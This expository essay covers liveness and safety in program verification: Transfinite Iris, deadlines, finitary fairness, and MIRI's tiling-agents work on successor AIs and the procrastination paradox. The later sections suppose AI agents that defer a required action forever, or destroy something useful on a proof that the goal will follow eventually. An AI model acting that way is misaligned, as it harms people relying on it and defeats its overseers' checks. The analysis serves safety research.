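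The same thing happens inside the logic. The formula ▷ⁿ⊥ is a false statement, ⊥, with $n$ "laters" in front of it, and it holds at index $i$ exactly when $i$ is below $n$. "For some $n$, ▷ⁿ⊥" is therefore true in Iris, because at index $i$ one can take $n = i+1$. But no particular $n$ makes ▷ⁿ⊥ true at every index. Similarly, the theory with "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent" as an axiom proved that a number of a certain kind exists, but did not prove of any particular number that it is of that kind. Iris lacks what Spies and colleagues call the existential property, which says that whenever "some x has the property Φ" is true, "x has the property Φ" is true for some particular x.

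Earlier researchers had avoided the problem by fixing a step limit in advance. "The program stops within 500 steps" is a safety property, so ordinary step-indexing can handle it. But for many programs, no one can state such a limit beforehand.

### Ordinals instead of whole numbers

Transfinite Iris keeps step-indexing but uses ordinals as indices instead of whole numbers. The ordinals start with the whole numbers and continue past them. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the first ordinal larger than every whole number, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Like the whole numbers, the ordinals are well-founded, but every set of ordinals also has an ordinal as an upper bound, whereas the set of all whole numbers has no whole number as an upper bound.

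This upper bound gives the logic the existential property. Suppose that "some x has Φ" is true at every index, but that for each particular x, "x has Φ" fails at some index $\alpha_x$. Let β be an ordinal at least as large as all the $\alpha_x$. Such a bound may not exist if the collection of possible x is too large. A claim that fails at one index also fails at every higher one, so "x has Φ" fails at β for every x. This contradicts the assumption that "some x has Φ" is true at β. With whole-number indices, the argument fails when no such β exists. In the endless-loop example, the second program would now also have to match the loop at index ω, and no whole number $n$ is large enough for that.

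To prove termination, Spies and colleagues give the program an ordinal as a budget. The proof can use an assumption that holds "later" only after the program has taken a step and the budget has decreased. This method cannot prove that the faulty wrapper terminates, because its budget would have to decrease forever, which is impossible for an ordinal.

The budget need not fix the number of steps in advance. Suppose a program calls a function $u$, which returns some number $k$, and then calls another function $f$ exactly $k$ times. If $u$ takes at most $n_u$ steps and each call of $f$ takes at most $n_f$, the proof can start with $n_u$ for the first call and ω for the rest. Once $u$ has returned $k$, the proof lowers ω to $k \cdot n_f + 1$, which is enough to finish. Spies and colleagues also treat a list of tasks in which a running task may add new ones. For each added task, the proof sets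 aside a fixed part of the budget to run it later. The tasks can therefore add only finitely many others, though the program's text does not fix the number.

The change means giving up a rule of Iris that allows ▷ to move past "some": if it holds later that some x has Φ, then there is some x that will have Φ later. In effect, the rule lets one choose x a step early. Spies and colleagues prove that no consistent logic can have this rule together with Löb's rule, the existential property and the principle that if ▷P is true, so is P.

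Let Q be the earlier claim, "for some $n$, ▷ⁿ⊥". If ▷Q holds, then by the rule ▷▷ⁿ⊥ holds for some $n$. This has $n+1$ "laters", so Q holds. So ▷Q implies Q, and Löb's rule gives Q without any assumption. The existential property then gives a particular $n$ for which ▷ⁿ⊥ is true. Removing the "laters" one at a time leaves ⊥, so the logic is inconsistent.

Transfinite Iris gives up the rule, so some existing proofs no longer work. Spies and colleagues adapted a number of Iris proofs with minor changes, but left others for later, including the type system of RustBelt, a project that verifies the programming language Rust. They covered liveness only for programs that do one thing at a time. Spies, Krishnaswami and Dreyer had already used ordinals in *Transfinite Step-Indexing for Termination* (2021) to prove that every program in a particular small language stops. That proof took 500 lines of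 computer-checked text in Transfinite Iris, and extending it to a richer language took 350 more.

### Concurrent programs since 2021

Transfinite Iris therefore did not yet deal with components that run side by side and wait for one another. Iris itself began to adopt ordinals in 2025, when a new version added support for them in the part of the logic that tracks who owns which resource, according to *Release of Iris 4.4 and std++ 1.12, Announcement of iris-contrib*. But whole-number indices still limit new work. *Multi-language Program Logics (Extended Version)* (2026) presents a logic for programs that combine several languages. The logic covers only safety properties, a restriction inherited from its underlying framework. It must also omit one of Iris's main features, because whole-number indices conflict with the way this framework lets a program make favourable choices. The paper identifies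 moving to Transfinite Iris as the remedy.

*Lilo* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does without step-indexing and avoids the circular definitions by sorting statements into layers. Its logic can also handle programs meant to run forever, such as two threads (processes that share memory) that both use a variable X. The first thread repeatedly writes 1 to X, waits until X has changed, and prints the new value. The second does the same with 2.

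These threads depend on each other without end, much like the copying processes, but both keep printing forever, provided each keeps getting its turn. Unlike the copying processes, each thread writes before it waits, so by the time it starts waiting, it has already done what the other thread was waiting for. To use the assumption about turns in a proof, Lee and colleagues give each thread a counter that goes down whenever another thread runs instead and resets to any number when the thread gets its turn. The counter cannot go down forever, so the thread must eventually get its turn.

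In *Lawyer*, Namakonov, Fasse and colleagues (2026) give this section's two difficulties as the main reasons why liveness proofs about concurrent programs are hard to split into parts: circular promises are unsound for liveness, and step-indexing looks only at finite runs. They keep ordinary step-indexing and use it to show that a program follows a simpler model, whose runs all stop if every thread keeps getting its turn. Each step of the model burns fuel, and a large barrel of fuel can be exchanged for a number of smaller ones after the program has started, much as ω can be lowered to any whole number. This method lets one prove once that a lock library works and reuse the result in proofs about programs that call it. A computer has checked all the results.

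In this approach, a thread that waits for another also receives fuel, so that it can keep checking whether the other has finished. To prevent circular waiting, each thread's obligations, the things it still has to do for others, have a well-founded ranking. A thread may wait for another only if all the other's obligations rank below its own. The two copying processes cannot satisfy this rule because each owes the other a 1, so each one's obligation would have to rank below the other's.

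## 1992 to 2009: deadlines turn achievement into prohibition

A step limit turns "the program stops" from a liveness property into a safety property, and a limit in seconds has a similar effect. People who specified real-time systems, such as flight controllers, had noticed this repeatedly before *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) explained it formally. "A response eventually comes" is a classical liveness property, but "a response comes within five seconds" is much like a safety property, because anyone with a clock can tell when five seconds have passed without a response.

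This works only if the clock keeps going. Henzinger therefore defined safety relative to a condition, such as the progress of time.

### Safety relative to the progress of time

The full definition stands in Henzinger's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (1991). Let C be the set of runs that meet the condition. Then P is a safety property relative to C if, for every run σ in C,

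$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; (\sigma_i\beta \in C \Rightarrow \sigma_i\beta \notin P).$$

This is Alpern and Schneider's definition restricted to runs in C. A violation must still become final after finitely many steps, but final now means only that no continuation within C can make up for it. Likewise, P is a liveness property relative to C if every finite beginning of a run in C can be extended to a run in both C and P.

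With a deadline, the lamp goal requires that whenever the lamp lights, some agent presses the button within five seconds. Each step of a run now records a clock reading as well as what happened. Suppose the lamp lights at reading 0 and no agent presses the button in the next three steps, at readings 2, 4 and 6. Whether the agents can still achieve the goal depends on which readings the clock can show later.

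If nothing constrains the clock, it could run backwards, so the next step could be a press at reading 3, within five seconds of 0. Any finite history can continue in a way that achieves the goal, so the goal is a liveness property.

If instead the clock never runs backwards but may stop, the history that ended at 6 is a final violation, so the goal is no longer a liveness property. It is not a safety property either. If the lamp lights at reading 0, and every later step also happens at reading 0 without a press, the run violates the goal, but no finite beginning of that run makes the violation final, because a press could always come next, still at 0.

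Now suppose that the clock never runs backwards and eventually passes every number, which rules out the run with the stopped clock. In any run that violates the goal, the lamp lights at some point, no press follows within five seconds, and the clock eventually reads more than five seconds past the lighting. From that step on, no later press can meet the deadline, so the goal is a safety property relative to this assumption about the clock.

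The deadline still relies on a liveness property, that the clock eventually passes every number t. But it no longer relies on an eventual press, and an agent can usually be much surer that time will pass than that a press will happen.

Henzinger concluded that people can write a goal with a deadline as a response that must come, which is often the more intuitive form, and then prove it with the simpler methods for safety.

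### Stopped clocks and shrinking steps

*An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) treats time as an ordinary variable, *now*. It expresses a deadline as a rule that *now* may not advance past a certain value until the required action has happened. Read as a program, this rule meets every deadline by stopping time, which Abadi and Lamport called an apparent absurdity. They answered that the rule describes which runs are acceptable, not what brings them about. A real clock keeps running whether or not the action has happened, so a real machine fits the description only if it acts in time.

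However, the description also accepts a run in which nothing, not even *now*, ever changes. To exclude it, Abadi and Lamport could add the requirement that *now* eventually passes every number. They needed this requirement only for proving liveness. One of their examples is a queue that must take in each message within a fixed time of its arrival. If a message waited forever, its deadline would stay fixed and *now* could never pass it, which would contradict the requirement. So the queue eventually takes in every message.

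Time can also keep advancing without ever reaching a deadline. Suppose the whole line of agents must press the button by second 5, and agent $n$ acts at second $5 - 5/2^n$. The agents then act at 0, 2.5, 3.75, 4.375 seconds and so on. Every agent can defer and correctly observe that the deadline has not passed. The clock advances at every step but never reads 5, even though infinitely many agents act. Computer scientists call these Zeno runs, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a finite distance into infinitely many parts. A minimum duration for every step would exclude them, but Abadi and Lamport found that this can complicate the description of some systems. Requiring *now* to pass every number also excludes them.

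Requiring time to grow without limit does not repair a specification whose timing rules contradict each other. Suppose the queue must send each message at most two seconds after the message reaches the front, but no sooner than three seconds after. Once a message reaches the front, time can never advance more than two seconds beyond that point. The only runs that meet the requirement are therefore those in which no message ever arrives, so timing rules about output end up forbidding input.

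Abadi and Lamport therefore also required that every finite history the rules allow have a continuation that obeys the rules and in which time grows without limit. They call a specification that meets this condition nonZeno. For a large class of specifications, the main thing to check is that no maximum delay is shorter than a minimum delay when both could apply at the same moment. Henzinger imposed a similar condition on descriptions of systems, because a machine that follows the rules one step at a time, without looking ahead, could otherwise "paint itself into a corner".

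### What a number buys and what it costs

With a deadline, an invariant can be enough to prove that something happens. The waiting program's invariant, $n + k = N$ (waits left plus waits so far), could not prove that the program ever pressed its button. But suppose the program must press the button within 100 steps and $N$ is less than 100. If it took 100 steps without pressing, $k$ would be 100 and $n$ would be negative, which it never is. So the program presses in time, provided it keeps taking steps.

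A deadline also helps when a computer does the checking. Kupferman and Vardi (2010) explain in *Model Checking of Safety Properties* that the usual tools look for a "bad cycle", a loop that a program could go round forever while violating its specification. A missed deadline shows up in a finite history, so the tools don't need to find a loop. The difference can be large for timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks. *Why liveness for timed automata is hard, and what we can do about it* proves that checking liveness for them is harder than checking safety, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

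To set a deadline, somebody has to choose the number of steps, $k$. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi point out in *From Liveness to Promptness* (2009) that the right number may depend on a system that nobody has built yet, and may change whenever the system does. They add that it may also be very large, which makes the specification large too, because "within $k$ steps" is short for a formula with $k$ nested parts (now, or at the next step, or at the one after that, and so on). Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn note in *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives* (2009) that people usually do not know what response time is achievable.

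If the number is too small, a useful system fails the check, or the specification becomes contradictory, as the queue's did. If it is too large, a system can pass and still be too slow to be useful.

Whether a program meets a deadline in seconds also depends on the hardware and the operating system. Henzinger reports the view that real-time verification is therefore pointless, and that a programmer whose program is too slow should use a faster machine. He agrees that timing depends on the machine but rejects the remedy, because the most important real-time systems, such as flight controls, respond to surroundings whose pace nobody can change.

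Counting steps instead of seconds does not remove the problem. If an engineer describes a program in more detail and each step becomes two, a limit of 100 steps allows only half as much work. "Eventually" means the same in both descriptions, which *Finitary Winning in Omega Regular Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn, 2009) gives as one of two strengths of ordinary liveness. The other is that it avoids complicated time limits.

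### Bounds without a number

Designers who write "eventually" often mean "within some reasonable time that I cannot state yet", as Kupferman and colleagues observe. The ordinary definition does not capture this. Suppose the lamp lights at steps 0, 2, 5, 9, 14 and so on, and an agent presses the button at steps 1, 4, 8, 13, 19 and so on. The waits are

$$1,\; 2,\; 3,\; 4,\; 5,\; \ldots$$

Every time the lamp lights, a press eventually follows, so the run satisfies □(lamp → ◇press). But the nth wait takes n steps, so for any fixed limit, all but finitely many waits exceed it.

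Finitary liveness excludes this run. It requires that no wait in the run be longer than some bound $b$, whose value is not specified and can differ from run to run. The requirement makes a difference only when the same kind of wait recurs, because after a single press, any wait that ends has a finite length.

For any particular $b$, "no wait is longer than $b$" is a safety property. Requiring only that some bound exists, without specifying it, is not a safety property, because no finite series of deferrals rules out every $b$, although an endless series does. It is a liveness property, since any finite history can continue with short waits. Alur and Henzinger, in *Finitary Fairness* (1998), proved that temporal logic cannot express this kind of requirement. One would have to write "the bound is 1, or the bound is 2, or ..." without end.

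Leaving the limit on waits unspecified also affects how much an agent must trust a successor's theory. Knowing that the theory is consistent is enough to trust its proof that every wait is at most 100 steps, and knowing that it is 1-consistent is enough to trust its proof that every wait ends. Neither is enough to trust a proof that "there is a $b$ such that no wait is longer than $b$", which has the same form as "from some time on, the valve stays shut". If the agent knows only that the theory is 1-consistent, it can conclude from such a proof that every wait ends, but not that one limit holds for all waits.

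An unspecified bound gives little guidance to agents who share the duty to press a button, because after a thousand deferrals the bound could still be 1001 or a million. It is more useful as an assumption about something the agents don't control, which is how Alur and Henzinger used it. Ordinary fairness requires only that every process keep getting its turn. Their version, finitary fairness, also requires each run to have some fixed limit on how many times in a row a process can be passed over.

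They argued that real systems usually satisfy this stronger assumption. A scheduler is the part of an operating system that picks which process runs next. A fair scheduler with only $k$ possible internal states cannot pass over a process more than $k$ times in a row. If it did, it would return to an earlier state during that time and could then repeat the same loop forever, never running the process. The assumption also fits processes on separate machines, provided that each machine's speed stays between two fixed limits. If a specification does not mention time, a program meets it for every choice of these limits exactly when it meets it under finitary fairness. A proof under finitary fairness therefore does not depend on how fast the machines are.

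The assumption fails if a scheduler picks between two processes by tossing a coin. With probability 1, both processes get infinitely many turns, but their waits have no upper limit. The assumption also fails if one machine becomes slower and slower relative to another.

Finitary fairness makes some termination proofs simpler. One of Alur and Henzinger's examples is a program with two stages. In the first, it adds 1 to a number $x$, which starts at 0, any number of times. In the second, it can subtract 1 from $x$ or idle, and it stops when $x$ is 0. Under ordinary fairness, the program always stops but can take arbitrarily long. The countdown in the proof has to start at ω and drop to $x$ when the second stage begins. Adding and idling do not lower the countdown, so the proof must also show that a step that lowers it eventually occurs.

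Under finitary fairness, let $b$ be the unknown limit on how many times the program can put off a step that it could take. Then $x$ never exceeds $b$. Let $c$ be the number of idle steps since the last subtraction. The countdown is now

$$2b^2 + 2b + 1 - x \quad\text{in the first stage, and}\quad 2bx + b - c \quad\text{in the second.}$$

The countdown is always a whole number, and every step lowers it. If $b$ is 3, the countdown starts at 25, so the program takes at most 25 steps. The proof works for every $b$, so nobody needs to know its value.

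Finitary fairness also makes the consensus problem solvable. In this problem, several processes each start with a 0 or a 1 and must all settle on one of these starting values, even if some of them fail. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no program can guarantee this under ordinary fairness if even one process may fail. Alur and Henzinger showed that a known algorithm solves the problem under finitary fairness, however many processes fail.

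The algorithm works in rounds. In each round, a process announces the value it prefers and, if nobody has yet written a value in the round's shared register, writes its own there. If it sees no announcement of the other value, it settles on its own value. Otherwise it waits, takes over the value in the register, and goes on to the next round. A slow process may overwrite the register after a faster one has read it, so that the two enter the next round disagreeing. To prevent this, the wait gets longer with each round. Once it exceeds the unknown limit, every slow process has had time to finish writing. The algorithm therefore eventually waits long enough without ever determining the limit, but it may need unlimited memory.

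Later researchers have used the same assumption where ordinary fairness was too weak. *Fair Termination for Parameterized Probabilistic Concurrent Systems* adopts it because an ordinary fair scheduler may delay a process for an arbitrarily long time, which made it impossible to prove termination for many of these systems.

### One bound for every run

Finitary liveness allows a different limit on waiting time in each run, so a system may satisfy it even though its users can't know in advance how long they might wait. Kupferman and colleagues asked for a single limit across all of a system's runs and called this promptness.

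A system can be certain to reach a goal eventually without any fixed deadline for reaching it. For example, a valve might start shut, and the system might be allowed to open it at most once, at any step, for exactly one step. In every run, the valve is eventually shut for good. But for any number $k$, there is a run in which the system opens the valve at step $k$, so no single deadline holds for every run.

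This cannot happen with a single press in a system with finitely many states. If every run contains a press, the press comes within as many steps as the system has states. During a longer wait, the system would visit some state twice, and it could then repeat the steps between those visits forever without a press.

Promptness is a property of a whole system. Any single run that satisfies "eventually" does so after some finite wait, so promptness can be assessed only by comparing runs. It therefore falls outside Alpern and Schneider's definitions, which apply to runs one at a time.

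To check for promptness, Kupferman and colleagues colour the steps of each run in alternating blocks of green and red, and require every wait to end within two blocks. If no block is longer than $k$ steps, no wait is longer than $2k$. A tool can therefore test whether a limit exists without searching for its value. Ordinary temporal logic can require each block to end, but it cannot require a common limit on the blocks' length. For that, the method relies on the system having finitely many states. A long enough block must then contain a loop, which the tool can look for.

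In the worst case, checking a system for promptness this way is no harder than checking an ordinary temporal logic formula. If a limit exists, it may grow in proportion to the system's size and exponentially with the formula's length. The method does not carry over directly to a line of agents that build ever smarter successors, because such a line might not have a finite set of states to search for loops.

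## 2012 to 2013: a chain of trusting agents that never presses the button

The programmers of Deep Blue, a chess computer, could not predict its moves, because then they could have played as well as it did. But they knew from its code that it was trying to win. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied how much an agent can rely on this kind of knowledge when it builds a smarter successor. An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors like itself, as a floor pattern continues from one tile to the next.

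### The parent's proof

In their model, an agent has a goal G and several possible actions. It may take an action only if it has found a proof, in its own theory, that the action leads either to G or to a fallback in which nothing important changes. If it finds no proof, it does nothing, which results in the fallback. Building another agent is also an action and needs the same kind of proof.

Suppose a parent that reasons in a theory $T$ wants to build a child that reasons in $T'$ and follows the same rule. The parent does not know which actions the child will take, so its proof has to cover every action $b$ at once. Write $\mathrm{Pr}_{T'}(\varphi)$ for "$T'$ proves φ". From the child's code, the parent can prove that the child never acts without a proof:

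$$\text{child does } b \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Pr}_{T'}(\text{child does } b \Rightarrow \text{fallback} \lor G).$$

The parent now needs to get from the existence of this proof to what it proves. The trust axiom for $T'$ does this:

$$\mathrm{Pr}_{T'}(\text{child does } b \Rightarrow \text{fallback} \lor G) \;\Rightarrow\; (\text{child does } b \Rightarrow \text{fallback} \lor G).$$

Together these show that any action the child takes leads to the fallback or the goal. If the child does nothing, the fallback holds anyway. Building the child therefore leads to one or the other, so the parent may build it.

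As with an invariant, the parent only has to check one step, so it never has to think about grandchildren. If the child wants to build one, it will need a proof for that action too, and the parent's argument already covers it.

Only the trust axiom lets the parent do more than inspect a program. If the parent already had the child's proof, and its own theory included the child's axioms, it could repeat the proof without the trust axiom. But then the parent would have to find the proofs itself, which defeats the purpose of building a child that is better at finding them. And if $T$ and $T'$ are the same theory, the parent runs into the Löbian obstacle.

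The obvious attempts to avoid this by weakening the rule for acting fail. For example, one could call an action acceptable if it leads to the fallback or the goal, or if the theory proves that it is acceptable. The parent could then accept the child's verdicts without a trust axiom, since anything provably acceptable would be acceptable by definition. But for any action, the theory would prove "if this action is provably acceptable, then it is acceptable". By Löb's theorem, it would also prove that the action is acceptable, even if the action is opening the valve.

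Another attempt lets the agent act if, for some number $k$, it is true that "the theory proves that", repeated $k$ times, "the action is safe". When the child acts on a proof that such a $k$ exists, the parent knows only that the theory proves this. The parent would still have to conclude that such a $k$ really exists, but a consistent theory can prove a false existence statement.

### Why the guarantee is "fallback or goal"

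The parent cannot normally prove that the child will achieve the goal, because the child may never find a proof for any useful action. To rule that out, the parent would have to know how the child's search for proofs turns out. It can prove that the child will either achieve the goal or never find such a proof.

If the goal and the fallback are outcomes that one can judge at a definite time, such as "the tank is full at step 100", this guarantee is a prohibition, and a child that never does anything satisfies it. Fallenstein and Soares explicitly divide the work between a suggester, which proposes actions together with proofs, and a component that checks the proofs. A bad suggester can waste the agent's time but cannot make it act without a valid proof. The check is meant to make the agent "almost certainly not destructive", a phrase they take from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, but whether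 the agent does any good depends on the suggester.

This reasoning fails when the goal G only has to be reached eventually. Suppose an agent breaks something valuable because it has a proof that G will follow at some time. The fallback is gone, but no finite history can show that G will never come. "Fallback or goal" is then no longer a prohibition, and a false proof about the future could do lasting damage without anyone ever being able to identify a violation.

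### Theories that weaken at each hand-off

The simplest way to satisfy the trust axiom is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let $W_0$ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let $W_{n+1}$ be $W_n$ together with the trust axiom for $W_n$. An agent that reasons in $W_7$ can approve a successor that reasons in $W_6$, which can approve one in $W_5$, and so on. Fallenstein and Soares note that all these theories are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists. But after seven hand-offs the agents reach $W_0$, and this argument does not justify any more.

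Each hand-off goes to an agent that reasons in a weaker, lower-numbered theory. If these agents are in charge of the button, and each one presses it unless it can justify leaving that to the next, they can defer at most seven times. The agent that reasons in $W_0$ has no weaker theory to hand over to, so it has to press. The limit on hand-offs makes this approach unattractive for building successors, but here it ensures that the button gets pressed.

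Weakening also deprives successors of theorems they might need. One example uses the same construction with Peano Arithmetic at the bottom, and a game in which a player cuts heads off a hydra, a branching monster that grows new heads after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whichever heads he cuts. Peano Arithmetic proves this for any given height of hydra, but not for all heights at once. It does prove "for every height, Peano Arithmetic proves that the player wins", and from this a parent with the trust axiom can conclude "for every height, the player wins". The parent can therefore approve the plan "when the hydra is dead, press the button" without knowing the hydra's height, but its child, one level down, cannot.

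Starting with a stronger theory only postpones the end of the chain. One can combine all the $W_n$ into $W_\omega$, add the trust axiom for $W_\omega$, and continue through the ordinals. An agent that reasons in $W_\omega$ trusts every $W_n$, so it can choose how many hand-offs remain, but it must choose a finite number. Descent from any higher ordinal also ends after finitely many steps, because the ordinals are well-founded.

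To build theories along the ordinals, logicians give the ordinals names that a machine can process. A name can be made to refer to itself, so something that looks like an ordinal can descend forever. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory*, the first stage on the way to a limit is the stage directly after that limit. The theory at the limit contains the theories of all the stages below it, including this one, which proves the limit theory consistent. The limit theory therefore proves its own consistency, and both theories are inconsistent.

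### A sequence that never runs out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found an infinite sequence $T_0, T_1, T_2, \ldots$ in which each theory has the full trust axiom for the next. In the straightforward version, each $T_n$ consists of Peano Arithmetic and the trust axiom for $T_{n+1}$. Gödel's methods permit this definition even though the sequence has no last theory. No theory in the sequence trusts itself, so Löb's theorem may seem not to apply.

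But it still applies to the sequence as a whole. Let D be the statement "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent", and suppose Peano Arithmetic proves D. Each $T_n$ contains Peano Arithmetic, so it proves that $T_{n+1}$ is inconsistent. Its trust axiom also lets it prove that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent. So $T_n$ is inconsistent for every $n$, and D is true. Peano Arithmetic can carry out this argument, so it proves "if D is provable, then D". By Löb's theorem, it proves D. Since Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, every theory in the sequence is inconsistent.

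Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided this by attaching a condition to the trust axiom. Let $\psi(n)$ mean "the number $n$ does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC". $T_n$ is now Peano Arithmetic together with, for each φ,

$$\psi(n) \;\Rightarrow\; (\mathrm{Pr}_{T_{n+1}}(\varphi) \Rightarrow \varphi).$$

A machine can check the condition for any particular number. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, every check succeeds. So $T_0$ proves $\psi(0)$, $T_1$ proves $\psi(1)$, and so on, and each theory trusts the next unconditionally. But Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that *all* the checks will succeed, because that would amount to a proof that ZFC is consistent. The argument about D no longer works, because it needed Peano Arithmetic to prove that every theory in the sequence trusts the next.

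The condition must concern a theory stronger than Peano Arithmetic. Suppose $\psi(n)$ were "$n$ does not encode a proof, in Peano Arithmetic, that Peano Arithmetic is consistent". If $\psi(n)$ holds, $T_n$ trusts $T_{n+1}$ as before. If it fails, Peano Arithmetic proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent, and so is $T_n$. Both cases can be proved in Peano Arithmetic, so it again proves "if D is provable, then D", and the sequence collapses.

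With ZFC in the condition, the theories are consistent provided ZFC is. Fallenstein proves this for a related sequence, and the proof carries over. Suppose first that ZFC is inconsistent, and let $n$ be the smallest number that encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in it. The condition fails at $n$, so the trust axioms of $T_n$ have no effect and $T_n$ proves just what Peano Arithmetic proves. Then $T_{n-1}$ amounts to Peano Arithmetic plus trust in Peano Arithmetic, $T_{n-2}$ adds trust in that, and so on up to $T_0$. The theories from $T_0$ to $T_n$ form a finite list in which each is weaker than the one before, and all of them are sound. So if ZFC is inconsistent, $T_0$ is consistent.

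ZFC can prove that last sentence. Suppose $T_0$ were inconsistent. ZFC could verify the contradiction and so prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem would make ZFC inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, $T_0$ is too. If $T_1$ were inconsistent, $T_0$ would prove both that $T_1$ is inconsistent and that it is consistent, and the same argument applies to each later theory in the sequence.

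Every theorem of $T_{n+1}$ is also a theorem of $T_n$, because $T_n$ can check the proof and then apply its trust axiom. $T_0$ therefore contains all the other theories. Agents still use $T_1$ because an agent reasoning in $T_0$ can approve a successor that reasons in $T_1$, but not one that reasons in $T_0$. The theories get weaker as $n$ increases, but all of them include Peano Arithmetic and full trust in it.

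### Consistent, but false of the ordinary numbers

Unfortunately, each of these theories also proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Let E be the statement "every $T_n$ proves that ZFC is inconsistent", and suppose Peano Arithmetic proves E. Then $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Within $T_n$, either ZFC is inconsistent, or $\psi(n)$ holds and the trust axiom applies. In the second case, what $T_{n+1}$ proves is true, so ZFC is again inconsistent. Every $T_n$ therefore proves that ZFC is inconsistent, which is E. This argument can be formalized in Peano Arithmetic, so E follows by Löb's theorem.

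So if ZFC is consistent, every theory in the sequence proves the false there-exists sentence "some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC", and therefore has only nonstandard models.

This could affect what an agent does even if it has no successors. Suppose an agent that reasons in $T_0$ wants the button pressed at some time. It could build a machine that searches all ZFC proofs and presses the button when it finds a contradiction. $T_0$ proves that the machine will eventually press the button. The agent could take apart something useful for materials, and it would have a valid proof that the result is "fallback or goal".

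### The button

A different condition would not have helped. Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that in any endless sequence of theories extending Peano Arithmetic, each with the trust axiom for the next, every theory proves a false statement about the natural numbers. The result assumes that arithmetic can describe the sequence, but agents would need such a description anyway to reason about their successors. Yudkowsky used the button to explain the theorem in *The Procrastination Paradox*, one of seven technical reports that MIRI released after a workshop in December 2013.

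Agent $n$ reasons in $T_n$, and $b_n$ is the statement that agent $n$ or some later agent presses the button. At its step, agent $n$ searches all proofs in $T_n$ up to some large maximum length. If it finds a proof of $b_{n+1}$, it leaves the button to its successors. Otherwise it presses. Without the length limit, an agent could search forever for a proof that does not exist and never press.

This looks like a cautious rule, since the worst an agent seems able to do is press needlessly. But $T_n$ can prove $b_{n+1}$ in a few lines:

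1. By its code, agent $n+1$ either presses or has found a proof of $b_{n+2}$ in $T_{n+1}$.
2. If it presses, $b_{n+1}$ is true.
3. If it has found the proof, the trust axiom gives $b_{n+2}$, so some agent after $n+1$ presses, and $b_{n+1}$ is true again.

The proof is the same for every agent except for the number $n$. Given a reasonable search limit, every agent finds it and defers. No agent presses the button, so $b_{n+1}$ is false for every $n$, although $T_n$ proves $b_{n+1}$.

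Each inference in the proof is valid, so the fault must lie in a premise, and the only doubtful premise is the trust axiom. $T_{n+1}$ proves $b_{n+2}$, which is false, so $T_n$ is wrong to trust $T_{n+1}$. Every other theory in the sequence is wrong to trust its successor for the same reason. The argument uses the trust axiom only for sentences of the form "some later agent presses", so an infinite sequence of theories that trusted one another only about existential sentences would fail in the same way.

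In Fallenstein and Soares's formal version of the paradox, the agent uses a single theory that trusts itself and is therefore inconsistent, so a bad decision is no surprise. In the December theorem the theories can be consistent, like the ones with the ZFC condition, so consistency does not guarantee that the button gets pressed.

Under the button rule, an agent without a proof presses the button, whereas in the tiling model it does nothing. A line of agents that does nothing forever in the tiling model ends in the fallback, so it satisfies "fallback or goal". Under the button rule, the fallback itself achieves the goal, so "fallback or goal" means the same as "goal". A guarantee that normally only forbids outcomes therefore becomes a proof that something will happen.

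The sequence with the ZFC condition shows what such a proof can be about. In any model of $T_0$, some number encodes a contradiction in ZFC. The condition fails at that number, so the agent there no longer has the trust axiom to justify deferring. The line in the model therefore resembles the finite countdown from $W_7$, but its end is much further away. That number is nonstandard, so no actual agent reaches it.

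Giving up proofs may avoid the trouble that begins with Löb's theorem, but it does not always avoid the button paradox. Demski notes in *Understanding Trust* that tiling research has mostly concerned agents that reason logically, and that Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski takes this as a sign that tiling results might be much simpler for probabilistic reasoning. But the paradox affects both Christiano's probabilistic system and reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. The argument above does not use Löb's theorem. It requires only that agents defer when they expect a later press, and that they trust a successor enough to take over its expectation.

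### The valve

The same agents, with the same theories, can also guard the valve. Let $v_n$ again stand for "the valve stays shut from step $n$ on". The agent at step $n$ keeps the valve shut at that step, then either locks it permanently or, if it has a proof of $v_{n+1}$ in its own theory, leaves it to its successor.

$T_n$ proves $v_{n+1}$ much as it proved $b_{n+1}$. Agent $n+1$'s code keeps the valve shut at step $n+1$. If the agent locks the valve, $v_{n+2}$ holds. If it hands the valve over, it has a proof of $v_{n+2}$ in $T_{n+1}$, and the trust axiom gives $v_{n+2}$. Either way, $v_{n+1}$ follows. Each agent finds this proof and hands the valve to the next, and this continues forever.

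This time the agents' conclusion is true. In the button proof, an agent could rely entirely on the trust axiom, because a later press makes its own press unnecessary. In the valve proof, the axiom covers only the later steps, and each agent has to keep the valve closed at its own step whatever its successor does. If every agent does this, the valve never opens.

There is also a more general reason why the theories cannot prove a false $v_{n+1}$. The statement is a for-every sentence, and if ZFC is consistent, these theories are too and therefore prove no false sentences of that form. The agents can thus reason in theories that are wrong about ZFC and the button and still be right about every prohibition they prove. The valve does not require full trust in the successor, and a sequence from the same December workshop limits trust to consistency.

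### Does it matter in a finite world?

In online discussions of the paradox, one commenter objected that the argument is a recursion without a base case. Each agent shows that its expectation is right if the next agent's is, but nothing establishes that any of them is right. This can only happen when the line of successors is not well-founded. In a finite universe, or if the first agent builds a countdown into its successors, some agent will press the button.

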